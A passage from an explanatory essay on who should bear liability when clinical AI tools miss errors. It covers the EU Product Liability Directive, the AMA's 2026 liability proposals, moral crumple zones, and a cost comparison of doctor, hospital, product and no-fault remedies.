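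The EU is moving the other way. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after that date. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took reasonable care, and it expressly treats software as a product. Three of its rules would matter for a missed AI error:

- A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient because someone else, such as a doctor, also contributed to the harm.
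- A contract can't limit or exclude its liability to the patient.
- If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume them once the patient shows that they are likely.

A developer would therefore still be liable if a doctor failed to notice a defect, although the developer might be able to recover part of the compensation from the doctor or hospital under national law.

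The patient still has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A wrong answer alone does not prove a defect, because even the best tool in the Stockholm study missed some bleeds, and people are not entitled to expect a tool that finds every one. A patient would have a better case if the tool performed much worse than its developer had promised, or if it missed bleeds that comparable products reliably find.

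The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove that someone's carelessness caused harm through AI, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal probably matters little to a patient like the man with the head injury. According to the proposal's preamble, the directive did not need to cover harm from a human decision that merely took AI advice into account, because the patient could trace that harm to the person who made the decision. The Commission apparently thought such a claim was no harder to prove than any other, even though it can be hard to tell whether a tool influenced a doctor who made the same mistake.

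The new directive will not apply in England because the UK has left the EU. England's Consumer Protection Act 1987 also imposes liability without fault for defective products, but it is unclear whether software on its own counts as a product.

### Blame without control

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people who work alongside automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but the blame they absorb protects the technology and its makers.

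One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went off because the system had sent the command to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Investigators found serious problems with the plant's design and the operators' training, but the public remembered the accident as human error. Cerner's ordering screen misled the surgeon in *Lowe* in much the same way, by showing the wrong start time.

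Elish's other main example is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot had handled the easy part of the flying, but it switched off when ice blocked the plane's speed sensors. The pilots had to take over in the hardest conditions, with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

Medicine has similar cases. The nurse in Mello's sepsis example did not choose the alert's threshold, but she was the last person who might have noticed that the patient was getting worse.

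However, a person with little control over a system may still have some control over the result. The radiologist did not design the bleed detector, but had the man's scan on the screen and could have seen the blood. The operators at Three Mile Island had no equally direct way to see the valve. Elish explains why blame tends to fall on the nearest person, but that person may still be at fault, depending on what they could see and had time to do.

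One party may also be blamed while another pays. In England, the NHS hospital that employed the radiologist would normally be liable for the mistake, and a national scheme would cover the compensation. The radiologist would probably pay nothing, but the General Medical Council could still investigate them. In the United States, doctors are more often sued themselves.

### The AMA's proposal

American doctors are now asking for protection from this kind of blame. In October 2026, the AMA published a plan for dividing responsibility between physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to keep AI from harming patients when so much of the tool's development and use is outside their control, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The plan also targets the indemnification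 clauses in vendors' contracts, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

The AMA adopted a more specific policy in November, which Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes. It calls for state and federal laws with three main effects:

- Physicians who used an AI product as intended would not be liable if it injured a patient.
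- AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.
- Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they had required the use of a particular product.

Patients would then bring claims against the manufacturer or vendor, and possibly the health system that required the tool, instead of suing the physician for malpractice.

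Under an earlier AMA policy reported by Nashville Medical News, anyone who requires the use of AI should bear the resulting liability, and developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures. Jesse Ehrenfeld, speaking for the AMA, told TechNation that liability belongs with whoever is best placed to reduce the risk, who often isn't the end user.

Ehrenfeld's principle is good, but it doesn't always favour doctors. Bettelheim describes two errors that worry doctors and other experts. In the first, a triage system underestimates how ill a patient is and the doctor never learns of it, so the doctor can't catch the error. In the second, AI recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete test results or an outdated diagnosis. An outdated diagnosis may be obvious from the patient's chart or a short conversation, and then the doctor is best placed to catch it.

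The policy also conflicts somewhat with the AMA's other positions. In June 2026, its delegates voted that AI should be an assistive tool under physicians' oversight, as the AMA announced in *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said that physicians "have to be in the loop". If doctors have to oversee AI because they catch its errors, it is hard to justify their asking for complete protection when they carelessly miss one.

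Some doctors have tried to combine the two positions. A resolution before the AMA in 2024 proposed making developers liable for their software while leaving physicians responsible for upholding the standard of care. According to Medical Economics, a speaker on an AMA panel described physicians as "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" but wanted developers to disclose what their tools can do. A legal shield of this kind would protect doctors from liability for errors that a competent colleague would have missed. Negligence law is already supposed to do that, so the main benefit would be to spare careful doctors a long lawsuit.

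If a broader shield protected doctors who use AI "as intended", developers could remove that protection by instructing doctors to verify every output. A legislature could avoid this by protecting doctors who took the precautions their profession recommends, regardless of the developer's instructions.

The rule on required tools is more promising, because it gives responsibility to the people who decide to require them. If a hospital insists that its radiologists see the software's result before they open a scan, it should answer for the effects of that arrangement. But doctors who are required to use a tool can still reject its advice, so a hospital that makes its doctors consult a chatbot shouldn't be held solely responsible when one of them prescribes penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy.

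#### Replies from hospitals, manufacturers and consumer groups

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI performs, because hospitals find it hard to identify flaws in opaque systems. This is a fair argument about flaws inside a model, but a hospital can compare a tool's results with final diagnoses without knowing how the tool works. The developer often can't see those diagnoses, so monitoring needs both the hospital and the developer.

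AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI and opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. That position is reasonable for a tool that drafts appointment letters, but less so for a bleed detector, whose misses can go unnoticed for years unless someone looks for them. The FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new framework, but its decision will not cover the many health tools that are not devices.

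Patient and consumer groups worry more about who will pay. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, criticised the draft AI Liability Directive because consumers would still have had to prove that someone was at fault. Shielding doctors from liability raises the same concern. If the man could not sue the radiologist, he would have to prove that the software was defective. The developer could reply that it had disclosed the error rate and that the tool had performed as promised. If the hospital had made the tool optional, it might not be liable either, leaving him with no compensation for an injury that a careful reading could have prevented.

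### Who would have the reason and the means to prevent the error?

The four main remedies differ in who pays and in what the payer could do to prevent the next injury.

| Remedy | Who pays | What the man has to show | What the payer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault by the doctor | The doctor's insurer or employer | A careless reading caused his injury | How carefully the doctor reads |
| Hospital liability | The hospital | Careless staff, or a careless choice, set-up or monitoring of the tool | The product, staffing, workflow and monitoring |
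| Product liability | The developer | A defect in the tool caused his injury | The model, the display and the instructions |
| No-fault compensation | A public or insurance fund | The injury meets the scheme's conditions | Little directly |

Suppose 200 hospitals use the same bleed detector on two million scans a year. A flaw in the software leads to 40 avoidable injuries a year, each costing $500,000, for a total of $20 million. With a $3 million update, the developer could prevent half of these injuries, or $10 million of harm a year.

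Each hospital sees about one of these injuries every five years, so with 20 radiologists per hospital, each would be involved in about one per century. No radiologist could discover the flaw from experience, and making radiologists pay for the injuries would not alert the developer to it. A hospital would save only $50,000 a year from the update, so no hospital would pay for it alone. The developer can fix the flaw, but it has a direct financial reason to do so only if it bears the cost of the injuries or expects to lose customers over them.

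Those figures support product liability for flaws in the software, but not for every error. On the night the man came in, only the radiologist could have noticed a bright line on his scan. If doctors were never liable for careless readings, some might read less carefully, although professional pride and medical boards would still give them reasons to take care. Mosier and Skitka's experiment with pilots suggests that the loss of deterrence might be small.

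Product liability could also lead developers to build tools that raise too many false alarms. A missed bleed can lead to a large claim, while a false alarm usually takes up a minute of a doctor's time and costs the developer nothing. A developer that is liable only for serious injuries could therefore lower its threshold and flag many more scans. The software would miss fewer bleeds, but radiologists might start to dismiss its flags, as they dismissed most of CAD's correct marks. Courts could limit this by considering a tool's false alarms as well as its misses when deciding whether it was defective.

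Hospitals have the widest choice of precautions. They can buy a better product, decide when radiologists see its results, give radiologists more time and have specialists reread scans. Hospitals can also bargain as a group with developers, and could demand that developers indemnify them, which would give developers a reason to fix flaws in their products.

English hospitals are already liable for their employees' carelessness. Many American radiologists are not hospital employees, so the hospital may not automatically be liable for theirs. But courts in many states have held that hospitals also owe patients duties of their own, following the Illinois case *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). A patient could therefore argue that a hospital was careless in choosing its software or in ignoring signs that it had got worse. The patient would need records that only the hospital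 has, and a hospital that never monitored its tool would have few of them. Hospitals would therefore have a reason not to monitor their tools, unless courts treat the lack of monitoring as a breach in itself.

#### Compensation without fault

No-fault schemes avoid the hardest questions because they compensate patients without determining who was careless. New Zealand's accident scheme covers many injuries from medical treatment and largely bars patients from suing for compensation. Denmark compensates a patient if an experienced specialist would have acted differently and avoided the injury.

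The Danish test works well for AI errors that clinicians miss. It compares the patient's care with the care an experienced specialist would have given, so a patient could succeed even if most trainees would have made the same mistake. The senior colleague's reading of the man's scan would be good evidence for him if other specialists agreed with it. Nobody would have to work out whether the radiologist had relied on the software. The man would still have to show that a better reading would probably have prevented his injury.

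Doctors might also report errors more openly if a report did not expose them to a lawsuit, and hospitals could use the reports to find where a tool fails. But because a no-fault scheme compensates patients from a fund, it gives developers and hospitals little financial reason to prevent injuries unless their contributions to the fund depend on their safety records.

In the example with 200 hospitals, $20 million of harm over two million scans comes to $10 a scan. The United States pays for vaccine injuries through a small tax on each dose, and a fund for AI injuries could similarly charge a levy on each scan. A flat levy would charge the developer of the worst tool in the Stockholm study as much per scan as the developer of the best. If the levy were based on each product's record, the $3 million update would cut the developer's charge from $10 to $5 a scan, saving it $10 million a year.

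To set such a levy, someone would have to count the injuries linked to each product, including those where the doctor also missed the problem. Without good monitoring, the fund would undercharge for the products whose errors are hardest to notice. A fund could also pay the patient first and then try to recover the money from a careless hospital or the developer of a defective tool. It would be better placed than the man to do this because it would see many similar claims and could afford experts.
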